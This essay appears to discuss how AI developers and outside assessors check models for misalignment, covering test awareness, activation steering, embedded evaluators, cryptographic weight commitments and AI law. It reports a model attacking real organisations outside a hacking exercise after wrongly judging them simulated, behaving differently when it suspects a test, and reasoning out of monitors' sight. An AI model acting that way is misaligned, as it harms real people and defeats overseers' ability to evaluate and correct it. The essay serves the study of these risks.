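Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 the Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network and left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications,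 that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible because a model that readily concludes its victims aren't real is dangerous whether or not it has a harmful objective. But it means that when a model suspects a situation is simulated, an auditor should discount its good behaviour more heavily than its bad behaviour.

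### Suppressing the suspicion

If researchers could remove a model's suspicion, they could find out how it behaves without it. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview in four steps:

1. The researchers recorded activations on pairs of similar prompts, such as one in which an AI agent recognises that it is being tested and one in which it does not.
2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a pattern for test awareness. They made two more patterns in the same way, one for whether anyone is monitoring the outputs and one for behaving differently when observed.
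3. They ran the audit again while steering the model away from one of these patterns at every token. The strength was a tenth of the typical size of the activations, roughly the most they could use without making the outputs strange.
4. They repeated the audit with control patterns from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Suppression made the model mention tests less often and misbehave somewhat more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Anthropic concluded that the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

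This is a better test than asking the model whether it would behave differently, but it assumes, among other things, that the suppressed pattern contains most of what the model represents about being in a test. Suppression reduced spoken suspicion without eliminating it, so some of the representation evidently remained. If a model's behaviour hardly changes, suspicion may have little effect on it, or the steering may have removed too little of the suspicion.

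The pattern also has to represent suspicion of a test and little else. A model that becomes less suspicious of tests may also become less suspicious of users, which would make it more willing to help with misuse even if it had never behaved well because it suspected a test. The control patterns show that steering itself doesn't cause the whole effect, but they can't separate these two kinds of suspicion. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that one of the representations that grew stronger during the model's training was "fake or suspicious content", which could cover both.

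Finally, as with any behavioural test, the audit must include situations where a bad objective would affect the model's behaviour once the suspicion is gone.

The card for Mythos 5.2 provides less of this evidence. cheema objects that it gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The estimate matters because the 43% figure counts only transcripts in which awareness appeared to influence a choice. If the influence usually made the model behave better, the audit overstates how well the model would behave in use.

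Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. It bases this on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and how the company trained these models. The conclusion is a judgement about probability, and readings of activations are only part of the evidence for it. The report acknowledges as a limitation that the models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

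### How researchers judge the evidence

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Since then, two leading teams have given up complete explanations of models as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

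The team was still interested in internal evidence. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, cites Anthropic's study of test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of useful work. For that study, researchers needed a pattern in the activations that they could suppress and a way to measure what happened, but not a full account of how the model computes its answers.

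A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes finding the causes of specific incidents and monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down. Lindsey says such work is becoming more urgent because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. He reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

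The UK AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from outside the companies. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If written reasoning becomes less informative, auditors will need internal evidence more, but that need won't make the evidence more reliable.

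Anthropic's own researchers warn that the verbalizer can invent details in individual readings, and they count a concept as solidly established only if it appears consistently, preferably across several tokens. They also had trouble explaining why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common late in training. The effects of individual features changed during training, so the researchers couldn't attribute the new behaviour to particular features becoming more or less active. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better, because it found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour.

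The optimists and the sceptics mostly agree that these tools can produce useful leads, and the Mythos Preview card contains several. They still disagree about how much it means when the tools find nothing. An investigator who finds features for concealment can look for the concealed action and confirm it in the transcript. There is no comparable way to check a result of nothing found, and the detection rates measured on model organisms are too low to substitute for such a check.

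### Outside assessors

A reader of a system card usually cannot repeat its internal analyses without access inside the company, because the weights, most of the transcripts and the tools belong to the developer. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable the documentation is but does not evaluate the models.

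Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access has to begin before the model is finished. Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a misaligned model could do harm while the company uses it internally, such as by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can judge these procedures from the model alone.

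In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Even before this arrangement, preparing records for an outside reviewer had exposed a gap in Anthropic's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during hacking tests. The search found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found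 no further cases of similar severity.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements also include procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

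Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment, that of their successors, or the controls on them. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it was unable to check.

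Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Rerunning an evaluation can't show this, because an evaluation can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders access similar to that of employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations they plan.

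On the announced terms, METR has broader access at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI, but checking internal evidence requires specific kinds of access. An assessor would need to run new prompts through the model, read the activations, choose which patterns to suppress and keep the results that the company would prefer not to publish. Reading the company's own analysis is much less useful, because the company has already chosen the tools and the examples. Under either arrangement, the public can't repeat the work, so it has to trust the assessor instead of the developer.

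### Proofs about committed weights

Cryptography could remove some of this need for trust. Before an audit, the developer would publish a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the weights and some secret random numbers. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later claim that it came from different weights. The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing them.

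Let W be the weights, r the secret random numbers and c the published commitment. Let T be a public test program, x its inputs and y its reported result. The developer proves that it knows some W and r for which

Commit(W, r) = c and T(W, x) = y.

T could include an internal analysis, such as running the model on 1,000 prompts, subtracting a stated pattern from the activations and outputting the replies. The auditor could choose the prompts after the developer has published c, so that the developer couldn't adjust the weights to suit them. To show that the test applies to the product, the developer would also have to prove that the answers customers receive come from the same committed weights, perhaps for a random sample of answers.

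Commitments to the weights would let a reader check whether the tested weights and the released weights were the same. This would address a weakness of the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic performed its internal analyses on various early versions of the model and says the results may not fully represent the final one.

But the proof would not show whether the test measures a goal. If the subtracted pattern represents suspicion of users instead of suspicion of tests, the proof would still be valid, but the conclusion would be wrong. A developer that chose both the weights and the pattern could pick a pattern that has little effect. The proof also covers only what T includes, so it would not cover a hidden instruction added to every customer's prompt unless the statement about the served answers covered the whole prompt.

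Computing time is another obstacle. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per proof, one machine would need about 22 days to prove a single run for each of 2,100 audit transcripts. Newer systems may be faster, but the largest models have many more parameters and an agent's transcripts can be very long. These proofs also typically use a rounded version of the model's arithmetic, which can differ slightly from what customers use.

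An assessor who works inside the company can check that the tested weights are the deployed ones by comparing a fingerprint of the tested weights with a fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers. This takes much less computation, but outsiders then have to trust the assessor.

### Legal requirements

As of early December 2026, no law in force appears to require developers to provide evidence from a model's activations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. A developer can comply without analyzing its models' internal computation.

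The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. It also lets the European Commission request access to a model for its own evaluation, through the model's interface or by other technical means. The Commission could use that power to support a white-box audit, but the Act doesn't require developers to perform one.

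New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like the California law, focuses on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework would include internal evidence only if the company promised it in the framework. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI presents its assessor programme, is voluntary.
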